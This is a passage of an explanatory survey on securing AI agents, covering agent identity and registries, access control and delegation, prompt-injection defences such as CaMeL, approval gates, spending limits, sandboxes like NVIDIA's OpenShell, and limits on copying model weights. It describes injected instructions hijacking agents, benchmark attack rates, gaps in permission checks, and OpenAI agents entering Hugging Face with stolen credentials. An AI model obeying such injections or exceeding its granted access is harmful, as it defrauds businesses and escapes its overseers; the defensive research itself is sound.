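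*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research survey, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. If nobody can verify the fraud checker, a valid signature from the courier's agent shows that the courier's agent answered a request, but not that the request came from the shop. The survey places only two papers in its category for identity and delegation.

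### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products to show companies how to apply security standards. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes doing this for agents, and lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards to try.

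Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The project's first phase is limited to agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It therefore covers the shop's own refund agent but not an unknown agent that emails the shop to demand a refund.

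Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. On 27 October, NIST followed with ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. The agent should have minimal, temporary and revocable access and be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover both consumer uses and companies' internal uses.

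NIST acknowledges that current standards do not fully meet every principle. The demonstrations and a practice guide are still to come. In November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments.

### Copies, forks, mergers and very short lives

The shop might run forty copies of the refund agent at once. They share a model and instructions, but each reads different emails, so a fraudster may hijack one without affecting the others. If all forty use one credential, the shop can't cut off the hijacked copy without stopping the rest. Chan and colleagues therefore attach an ID to each instance, meaning a copy with its own history, memory and tools, much as an operating system numbers its running programs.

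Separate IDs create the opposite risk, that one operator presents many copies as independent parties, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For example, a seller could use forty agents to post forty favourable reviews. The reviews site would need to know that all forty belong to the same principal, even if it doesn't learn who that is.

An agent forks when its copies diverge. If staff give copy 27 a new returns policy, tests of the original no longer apply to it, so it needs a new ID with a record of its parent. In a merger, the shop might combine the memories of its refund agent and its supplier-payments agent into one agent with two parents. Giving the merged agent both sets of permissions would give it more access than anyone had approved, so it is safer to give it neither set until someone reviews it.

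Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that an ID system should track this ancestry and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not specify a method. Applying to a distant registry could take longer than a very short-lived agent exists. A service on the same host can issue credentials faster, but they need to expire when the agent does. A five-minute token would last about 15,000 times as long as a 20-millisecond agent, and anyone who obtained the token and its key could use it until it expired. The log entry has to be kept much longer, since a customer may not notice a mistake for weeks.

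### What attestation adds

A token identifies copy 27, but the payment company might also want to know what software copy 27 is running. Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on which machine. SPIFFE's check of a program's fingerprint is a simple form. A stronger form uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides a program's memory even from the machine's owner. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The payment company can then compare the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts.

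This would expose an operator who passed an audit with one program and then ran another. It also makes a credential harder to copy onto a different machine. But an attestation of the shop's harness provides no evidence about the model, which runs elsewhere, unless the model's developer supplies a second attestation.

Even complete attestation doesn't establish that the agent is still doing what its principal wants. If a hidden instruction in an email redirects the refund agent, the code and the model don't change, so every fingerprint still matches. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as the difference between authenticating the container and authenticating its content.

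### A registry for agents that are strangers

The methods above work best when both sides trust the same identity provider. But a customer might send her own shopping agent to claim a refund from a shop that has never encountered it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design for such cases, which came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. The design uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs), which link an agent to a responsible person or company without revealing who that is.

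The customer first registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records her as its principal and issues the identifier. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means a different identifier for each counterparty, so that two shops cannot match their records to track her. Hadfield and colleagues don't spell this out. The customer can also file an agent profile, which lists the models the agent uses, the tests run on them, the agent's provider and principal, what the agent may do and who approved that.

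When the agent contacts the shop, the shop chooses how much to check. For a $38 kettle, it might ignore identity or just confirm with the registry that the identifier exists. For a $2,000 camera, it might ask for the part of the profile that shows whether the agent may accept a settlement. The agent can let the shop see only that part.

If the agent turns out to have made forty false claims, the shop can present the agent's identifier in court. A neutral third party holds the sensitive data linked to that identifier in escrow and releases some or all of it after due process, so the shop can learn whom to sue.

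A drawback of pairwise identifiers is that a shop receiving a photograph of a cracked lid cannot tell from the identifier that the agent has sent the same photograph to four other shops. Only the registry could make that connection, and only if its rules allowed it to check.

Hadfield and colleagues say the design needs no new law or government body and could begin with existing and proposed standards. They report no trial of it. A later section covers who should run the registries.

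### Objections to agent IDs

The privacy objection is that a system for tracing agents also traces people. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and they conclude that not every use of an agent should require an identity. Optional, tiered checks partly address this objection, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic proof that hides a credential's contents leaves a record of when someone requested it. If shops query a registry for every purchase, its operator could learn a great deal about a customer's habits without opening her profile. Having agents carry signed proofs that shops can verify without contacting the registry would reduce the problem.

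A registry that holds so many identities is also a valuable target for thieves. Hadfield and colleagues propose limiting what registries collect and keeping sensitive data in escrow. Splitting the data between organisations would force a thief to break into more than one. But some organisation must still be able to link an identifier to a person, or no one could disclose that person's identity after harm occurs.

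A stolen identifier would lead investigators to the wrong person. Binding credentials to keys makes theft harder, and an identity provider can warn services immediately when it withdraws a credential, so they need not wait for it to expire. Neither measure helps if a theft goes unnoticed. Courts would need to treat an identifier as a lead, not proof, just as they do with a number plate seen at a crime scene, since the car may have been stolen.

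The hardest objection to answer is that criminals won't register their agents. Hadfield and colleagues would require IDs for consequential activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Unregistered agents could still exist, but they couldn't use these services. That is a reasonable answer for services that an agent has to ask for access, but it doesn't cover break-ins. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and software flaws, and wouldn't have needed to show an ID. Hadfield and colleagues use that breach to argue for IDs, but it is better evidence for monitoring by the company that runs the agents.

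Agents can also avoid ID checks by passing as people. If a customer gives her agent her password and lets it use her browser, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Fisher and Galluzzo call such consumer cases the greater challenge, because the company has little or no control over the agent's identity. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is exploring ways to bind an agent's credential to its user's identity, but NIST describes the work as early. People will probably keep sharing passwords until the safe method is also easy.

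### What remains open

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and named five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. One is accountability along chains of delegation, and another is protecting an agent's identity from hijacking, copying and impersonation.

The third gap concerns oversight and enforcement. In the Gravitee survey, organisations were 82% confident that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. The review calls this a "near-twofold gap", which oversimplifies because the two percentages measure different things. Its argument about enforcement doesn't depend on them. A rule strict enough to block untrustworthy agents will also block honest ones whose owners can't afford the paperwork, and some of those owners will move to channels that aren't logged. For example, a one-person shop could lose access to a payment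 service while a well-funded fraudster passes the checks.

The fourth gap is overhead. If every agent in a group checks every other, ten times as many agents need roughly a hundred times as many checks. The refund agent deals with only a handful of services, so the number of checks it needs should grow far more slowly, but the review finds no baseline measurements for large fleets.

The review concludes that designers cannot extend identity systems built for people to cover agents. NIST takes nearly the opposite view, that designers should build on established standards. NIST's case is stronger for an agent inside one company, where workload certificates and two-name tokens already work. The review's conclusion fits better when a chain crosses several companies.

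The remaining gap, which the review calls the most fundamental, is that these checks don't establish an agent's intent. When a fraudster's email persuades the refund agent to pay a false $95 claim, the token is still valid, the signature is correct, and the log accurately names both the owner and copy 27. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that cryptography can ever prove what an agent is trying to do. Even when the shop knows exactly which agent asked for the refund, it still has to decide whether to allow it.

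## What should an agent be permitted to do?

Companies already have several ways to decide who may do what. The most familiar is role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "refunds clerk", and assigns each employee one or more roles. Attribute-based access control applies a rule to each request, based on facts about the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, the shop could allow a refund only if the requester works in customer service and the order is less than 30 days old. In capability-based access control, the requester presents an unforgeable token that specifies a resource and what the token's holder may do with it, much as a cinema ticket admits its holder to one screening. The access tokens described in the previous section can carry permissions this way.

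Fixed roles suit agents badly because a role covers a whole job, while the permissions an agent needs change with each task. A refunds clerk can refund any customer, and the shop relies on her judgement to refund only those with a valid complaint. An agent with the same role might refund the wrong customer because it misread an order number or followed a hidden instruction. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) gives an example of a rule that roles can't express: an agent may open a dataset only while it acts for a particular user in a particular workflow.

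Attributes can express that rule, but attribute-based systems evaluate each request separately, so they may allow a series of requests that are harmless individually but not together, such as forty refunds of $95. Capabilities fit single tasks well, since the shop can issue one for each complaint and let it expire. The shop still needs a rule for what each capability should allow.

### The intersection rule

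The gateway should allow an agent's action only if the user may take that action, company policy lets the agent take it, and the current task covers it.

Suppose the shop lets a customer service employee refund up to $5,000 to any customer. The agent may refund up to $100 when it handles the mailbox by itself, and up to $200 when an employee assigns it a case. An employee assigns it a complaint from customer 311.

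| Limit | Customers | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's rights | Any | $5,000 |
| Agent's policy | Any | $200 |
| Task's scope | Customer 311 | No separate limit |
| Effective permission | Customer 311 | $200 |

If customer 311 returns a $340 coffee machine, the employee has to make the refund herself because it exceeds the agent's limit. If her own limit were $150, the agent's would fall to $150 too, so she couldn't use the agent to exceed her rights. The agent's policy limits the damage a faulty agent can do, even when it works for the owner. The task's scope prevents one customer's email from causing a refund to another customer.

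The scope is the hardest of these to set, because someone has to turn "Deal with this complaint" into a customer number before the agent reads the complaint. If the model sets its own scope after reading the complaint, a fraudster who wrote it can influence the scope. The shop could instead take the number from the case the employee opened.

Vague tasks also make agents easier to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, includes banking tasks that leave different amounts to the agent's discretion. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

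### Eight months at Microsoft

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that applies the intersection rule to agents that help run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. For each tool call, the system combines the rights of the person who delegated the work, the agent's role and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is in progress. It checks access to the platform, the tool, the function, the values in the request and the context, and blocks the call if any check fails. For instance, an agent might be allowed to look up devices, but not those in a production environment.

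Malik and colleagues report that more than 20 agents made no unauthorised writes (changes to data or equipment) over eight months. The system took 3.2 milliseconds on average to decide whether to allow an operation, and 99% of decisions took no more than 8.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. It blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, and refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated abilities they didn't have.

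Microsoft reported no unauthorised writes partly because it gave its agents no write access to core platform services or network devices. An agent could change a device only through a playbook, a fixed procedure that people had written and tested. Agents could write to some monitoring and corporate systems, but a mistaken change that the rules permitted would not count as unauthorised. The figures also come from Microsoft employees evaluating their own system, and exclude any attempts the system failed to detect.

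The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many unauthorised writes the same agents would have made under ordinary roles. Its only before-and-after comparison is of the median time to change a policy, which fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 after Microsoft let the team behind each tool write that tool's policies.

A self-reported study like this can show that a company can run detailed checks on working agents for months without slowing them much or blocking much legitimate work. To show that the checks prevent harm, Microsoft could run the same agents on the same tasks in a test environment, with and without the checks, and include planted prompt injections.

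Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also causes a problem when an incident occurs at night, because the person whose rights the agent borrows must have an active session. The shop has the same problem with a complaint that arrives at 3 a.m. The owner could grant the agent a small standing permission in advance, and the agent's $100 limit is in effect such a permission.

### Passing authority to another agent

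The rule applies again when the refund agent asks the fraud checker for help. The fraud checker's authority for this job should be the intersection of what the refund agent passes on and what the fraud checker's own policy allows. An intersection can't be larger than either set, so authority never grows from one step to the next. The employee can refund any customer up to $5,000. The refund agent can read customer 311's orders and refund her up to $200, and the fraud checker can only read her orders. If the fraud checker consults a courier's agent, that agent needs access to only one parcel's record.

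Delegation is risky when the receiving agent has wide access of its own. The fraud checker serves the whole shop, so it can read every customer's history. If it uses that access for any request, a hijacked refund agent could get a stranger's address by asking for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tallam therefore requires the original user's authorisation at every later step, but does not treat it as sufficient. The company should also be able to withdraw the delegation at any point in the chain.

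Microsoft's playbooks are an exception to this rule because a playbook can make changes that the agent requesting it cannot. This is reasonable because the extra permissions belong to a procedure that people have reviewed, but the playbook has to check its inputs carefully.

An agent's authority can also expire or change while it is working. If a company withdraws permission but the agent's token remains valid, the number of actions the agent can still take is at most its speed multiplied by the token's remaining life. An agent that makes two calls a second could make up to 600 more calls if its token has five minutes left. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead. A token good for ten uses allows at most ten more actions, however fast the agent is.

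Reducing agents' authority doesn't settle what information they may combine. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One agent coordinates the work, a second collects documents and a third writes the summary, but the second can't access a restricted memo about a possible liability. Even if every access is legitimate, the summary will mislead the analyst if it looks complete. In other cases, two permitted datasets together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general and asks for records that link each result to its sources, so that a company can find everything an improper access affected.

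Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, also describes three faults that occurred in a production system without any attacker. In one, the software failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and continued with wider access. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead. Likewise, if the shop's gateway cannot determine which customer a task concerns, it should reject the refund rather than drop that condition. Three faults in one system are too few to show how common such failures are, but they do show that access control would still be needed if prompt injection were stopped.

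### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

The intersection rule limits what a fraudster can gain through prompt injection, but it doesn't prevent the attack. A fraudster has no right to order refunds, but text in his email can lead the agent to use its own right on his behalf, which makes the agent a confused deputy. If he makes a false $95 claim on a real purchase, the refund satisfies all three limits.

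Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in documents, filtered out suspicious text, and marked outside text so that models can recognise it. These defences depend on a model behaving as intended, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, concludes that they reduce the risk without solving the problem. Results also vary with the test. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more changeable tasks, it completed 53.4%, and attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo.

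Attacks that adapt are harder to stop than fixed ones. In the AutoDojo tests, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but 8.2% of AutoDojo's generated attacks succeeded. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, prevents outside text from adding actions to the agent's plan, so it does not have to recognise an attack. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. For a refund, it would work like this:

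1. A privileged model reads the employee's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but never the customer's email. It writes a short program to read the email, extract the reason for the complaint, look up the order and refund it if the shop delivered it within 30 days.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the value. This model has no tools.
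4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid refunds to a card number that came from an email.

If the email also asks for the shop's customer list, the program doesn't send it, because it has no step for doing so. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Outside data cannot add new steps, but it can affect which of the planned steps run, so a customer can still influence the outcome by lying about the kettle.

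CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but often completes far fewer tasks as a result. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper proposes. The adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. For *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With its policies switched off, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the runs, depending on the model, and a few attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the runs.

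Both comparisons come from researchers with a rival design, and the banking sample is small. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's original completion rate at 67%, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to other systems'. The lower figures are still plausible because the design has two inherent limitations. The plan has to anticipate what the agent will find, and some legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data.

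If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, a policy that blocks payment details from files makes the task impossible, while one that accepts them may let a forged bill through. Garby and colleagues let their agent's planning model approve particular uses of outside data before seeing any of it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow. They also found that in about two-thirds of their combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include. Any plan written in advance would generally stop those attacks, so a high overall score partly reflects easy cases.

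CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass messages to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent copied this instruction into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user and sent the email.

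Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and stops any tool's output from entering the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. These tests left out CaMeL's data policies, which had major drawbacks in the banking tests.

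One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. So for the strongest models, the main reason to use CaMeL is to defend against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

The design is harder to use when an agent works through a screen, because the agent normally has to look at it before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still make an agent follow the wrong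 planned alternative. This work and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* each share at least one author with the original CaMeL paper.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that type commands into a computer. A control based on CaMeL did not clearly reduce successful attacks across five models. The researchers adapted only CaMeL's policy check, not the full system, and limit their conclusion to that adaptation.

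The refund agent is a good candidate for CaMeL because most complaints follow a few patterns that the shop can plan for. CaMeL would be more limiting for a coding agent that has to investigate an unfamiliar fault.

### When should a person approve?

An approval gate pauses an action until a person agrees to it. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers. Reading open data needs only a basic check. A change within the user's own environment needs a quick confirmation if it depends on untrusted data, and an irreversible or externally visible action needs stronger approval. Applied literally, the third tier would cover every reply to a customer, since each one is externally visible. The shop could exempt replies that use a fixed template and go to the address on the order.

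Asking for approval too often defeats the purpose. If the shop handles 300 refunds a day and an employee spends 20 seconds on each, approvals take 100 minutes a day, and she may soon start approving refunds without reading them. Tallam and Miller call this prompt fatigue, but they don't measure it in people who supervise agents. The shop could measure it by occasionally inserting a test refund that the employee should refuse.

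Whether an action can be undone is often a better guide than its price to whether an agent should be allowed to take it, since the shop can't recall an email that discloses a home address. Reversibility also depends on the system around the action, as when PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. A delay can make an action reversible for a while, as Railway has now done with deletions. The shop could hold refunds overnight so that an employee can review the whole batch and more easily spot forty similar claims, although honest customers would then wait longer.

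The approval screen should take the order and amount from the shop's records rather than from the agent, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive summary. Approval should cover only that exact refund, so the agent can't change the amount afterwards. At Microsoft, several people must approve changes to production systems, and agents cannot start the approval process themselves.

Software can make some of these decisions instead, but it has to be accurate and cover every route to an action. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In deliberately ambiguous cases, the system failed to stop 81% of the actions it should have blocked. It also never checked 36.8% of the actions that changed something, because the agent made those changes by editing files. The error rate is probably lower in everyday use, but making the system more accurate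 would not help with actions it never checks.

### Spending limits

Besides its limit on each refund, the shop needs a daily limit on total refunds to stop a fraudster who makes forty claims of $95. A daily limit of $500 would stop him after five. All copies of the agent have to share this limit, since forty copies with $500 each could pay out $20,000. The gateway also has to reserve the money before it sends a payment. Otherwise, two copies could check the remaining balance at the same moment and both spend it. A separate limit at the payment company would still work if someone took over the gateway.

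Payment protocols for agents can carry proof that a user intended a purchase. Hadfield and colleagues note that most of these protocols standardise how agents make transactions but do not address how much money an agent could accumulate. They suggest restricting the kinds of transactions agents can make and agreeing on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

Restrictions that are too tight could push agents towards less regulated systems. Cryptocurrencies are the main worry, because they have no built-in identity checks and nobody can reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This safeguard would depend on the agent's own behaviour, unlike a limit set by a payment company, so it would not restrain an agent whose operator had trained it differently.

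## How are agents and models isolated?

The shop's $100 limit works only if every refund has to pass through the gateway. If the refund agent could open its own connection to the payment company, or find the payment key in a file, it could bypass the gateway's check. Isolation prevents these workarounds. Developers also isolate the model itself, because anyone who copied its weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) could run it without the developer's safeguards.

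### From one process to the whole network

Suppose a café chain sends the shop a spreadsheet of forty faulty kettles, and the agent writes a short script to add up the claim. The script runs as a process, which is a running program. To open a file or a network connection, the process has to make a system call, a request that the kernel (the core of the operating system) can deny. On Linux, the kernel features Landlock and seccomp restrict which files a process can open and filter its system calls, respectively. The shop can also run the process under an account without administrator rights.

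A container gives a process its own files, list of running programs and network settings. It starts quickly and needs little memory because it uses the host's kernel. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, is usually much simpler than a full kernel, so there are fewer places where it could have flaws.

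The shop can also create a new container or microVM for each complaint and delete it afterwards, along with anything a malicious attachment left there. This is practical only if new environments start quickly. The cloud company Unikraft claims that copying a running microVM interrupts the original for a few milliseconds at most. NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* instead gives each user one persistent virtual machine. That separates one employee's work from another's, but a malicious file from one task can still be there during the employee's later tasks.

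Egress allowlists and gateways control what leaves the host. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access so each tool only reaches* (2026) describes an allowlist that permits a connection only if the same entry lists both the destination and the program making the request. A package installer could then reach a package registry while the agent's own script could not. But an allowlist doesn't control what a permitted program sends to an approved address. A gateway can inspect the request and, for example, let the agent read an order but not change it.

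| Layer | What it still shares with the outside | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, and any files the limits allow | Everything else the process's account can reach |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and its other containers |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the physical machine | The host and its other virtual machines |
| Single-use environment | Outside services, such as a package store | Data and changes left over from earlier tasks |
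| Egress allowlist | Every approved address | The rest of the internet |
| Monitored gateway | The services behind it | Those services, and any credentials the gateway holds |

The layers work best together. For instance, NVIDIA says that its system-call filter stays active on a process even if the process's container fails. Separate sandboxes can still have the same weakness if they share a component, as OpenAI's did in July with the package service.

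### OpenShell

OpenShell is open-source software from the chip maker NVIDIA for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a design in which the agent has no network access of its own. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles each of the agent's connections. A third component, called the gateway, creates the sandboxes and sends the supervisors their policies. Despite its name, the gateway does not carry the agent's traffic.

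If the refund agent ran in OpenShell, an order lookup would work like this:

1. The harness, inside the sandbox, tries to connect to the order database.
2. The sandbox software holds the request and identifies the program that made it, using the operating system's records and not a name the agent supplies.
3. The request goes to the supervisor over an encrypted channel, which is the only way out of the sandbox.
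4. The supervisor checks the request against the shop's policy.
5. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection and relays the reply.

The harness holds only a placeholder for the credential, so an intruder in the sandbox would not find the database key. The intruder could still find the customer's name and address, because the agent needs them.

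The agent can't start until the supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place. If the supervisor disconnects later, the sandbox freezes the agent until the supervisor reconnects or, in some shared installations, a replacement takes over with signed permission. If neither happens before a deadline, OpenShell terminates the workload. Engineers call this failing closed, because a broken control stops the agent instead of leaving it unsupervised. Stopping is acceptable for tasks that can wait, such as a refund, but a sudden stop could be dangerous in a system that runs physical equipment. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* allows such systems to fall back to controlled operation.

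OpenShell blocks other connections in different ways depending on the software it runs on. With Docker and Podman, which run containers, it turns off the sandbox's networking. With a virtual machine, it provides no network device. With Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, the sandbox keeps a network connection, but a rule allows it to reach only the supervisor, so the isolation depends on the cluster enforcing that rule.

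This design is recent. In NVIDIA's June 2026 documentation, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. By November, NVIDIA had moved the supervisor outside. The change matters because the supervisor decides what to allow and handles the real credentials, and a boundary now separates it from any code the agent runs.

Operators can change network rules while an agent works, but they have to recreate the sandbox to change its file and process limits. An agent can also propose a network rule. OpenShell then uses formal verification, a mathematical check of everything a policy would permit, to look for risky new access, such as a new address that would receive credentials. If it finds any, the proposal goes to a person instead of being approved automatically. The check can show that a policy stays within the operator's limits, but not that the limits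 are sensible. If the shop's limits included the drive with the payroll files, a rule that opened the drive could pass.

NVIDIA acknowledges that this kind of enforcement is "not infallible", since a policy can be wrong. Its documentation is the company's own description of the design, not an independent test. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that there is also a legal gap, because a company's own runtime controls may determine what an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts.

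### What belongs inside the sandbox?

NVIDIA does not trust a modifiable harness to enforce limits, so it puts the harness inside the sandbox, together with its plugins, MCP processes and any code the model directs. The sandbox also has to exist before the agent starts, because if it were just another tool, the agent could act without using it.

When one agent calls another, NVIDIA gives the second its own sandbox, with limits it can't exceed. Red Hat (2026), a software company that works with OpenShell, explains why using the example of an agent that investigates faults by reading customer requests, performance figures and past incident reports. The agent holds credentials for all three systems, so one compromised source exposes the other two. This is also a reason to give the refund agent and the fraud checker separate sandboxes, since the fraud checker can read every customer's history.

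A supervisor on the same machine as the agent still depends on that machine. In September 2026 NVIDIA introduced Sentry, a watchdog that runs on a separate processor and so should keep working if the agent's host is compromised. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon, not left to the agent* (2026), this processor sits on the agent's path to its model, and Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that few details are available about what this means.

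### A separate channel for agents

OpenShell helps a company contain its own agents, but a payment company must handle requests from agents that other companies run. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which would carry these requests separately from other traffic. They compare the channels to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts unfamiliar devices, and to the separate systems where payment companies keep cardholder data.

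A channel could be software, such as an API or a browser made for agents. It could also be part of the internet's infrastructure, such as a reserved block of network addresses or separate routing for agents. The payment company could suspend the channel during an attack, require agent IDs on it, and set special rules for reversing mistaken payments. An API made for agents has fewer places to hide an instruction than a web page, though its text could still contain a prompt injection.

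The difficulty is getting agents to use the channel. The payment company could attract them by allowing more requests per minute there than on its ordinary website. It could also treat any visitor that acts faster than a person as an agent and restrict what it can do. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, are unreliable.

In 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that there might be little time to encourage adoption of a dedicated channel for agents. Agents then struggled with websites made for people, which was an incentive to use such a channel, but better agents would need it less. That incentive has probably weakened since, because some agents now work through ordinary screens. Any agent that stays on the ordinary website escapes the channel's rules. It is less harmful for a conventional program to end up on the agent channel, because the program then only has to follow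 those rules.

### Protecting the weights

The shop doesn't hold the weights of the model it uses, so their security depends on the model's developer. The usual framework for securing weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

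The security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the attackers that a system can withstand. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that SL1 protects against amateurs and SL3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. At SL5, a system could withstand a state that has made it a priority target. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn this level into a standard for AI data centres. They define it cautiously, as security that "could plausibly thwart" attacks by such states.

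Anthropic described several of its security measures when it activated a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Two people have to authorise access to a model's weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. The security measures were meant to protect the weights from attackers other than states.

Anthropic also said it had put in place "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. These controls work because weights are large. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts a frontier model's weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

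Copying the weights takes at least their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. One terabyte takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), or about 2.8 hours at 100 MB/s. A security team has a good chance of noticing and stopping an 11-day transfer, but one that takes under three hours could finish overnight. Because the cap only delays copying, it is useful only if someone is watching and can cut the connection.

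The developer also has to leave enough bandwidth for its customers. A service that sends them one terabyte of text a day needs an average of 11.6 MB/s, which is enough to upload a terabyte of weights in a day if nothing else uses the connection. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from 2024, predicts that an AI company's most powerful model will probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over its lifetime than the size of its weights. That ratio is low enough for an upload cap to be a real obstacle to stealing the weights, but not low enough to leave a comfortable safety margin.

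The post suggests a way to widen it. The developer trains a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, to imitate the strong one, and keeps one copy inside the protected network and another outside. When the weaker model predicts the next piece of text well, the servers send only a short code, which the outside copy uses to reconstruct the text. If this cut the traffic to a tenth, the service in the example could lower its cap to about 1.2 MB/s, and copying the weights would take ten days instead of one.

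A cap protects small secrets much less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

### Checking the machines that run the model

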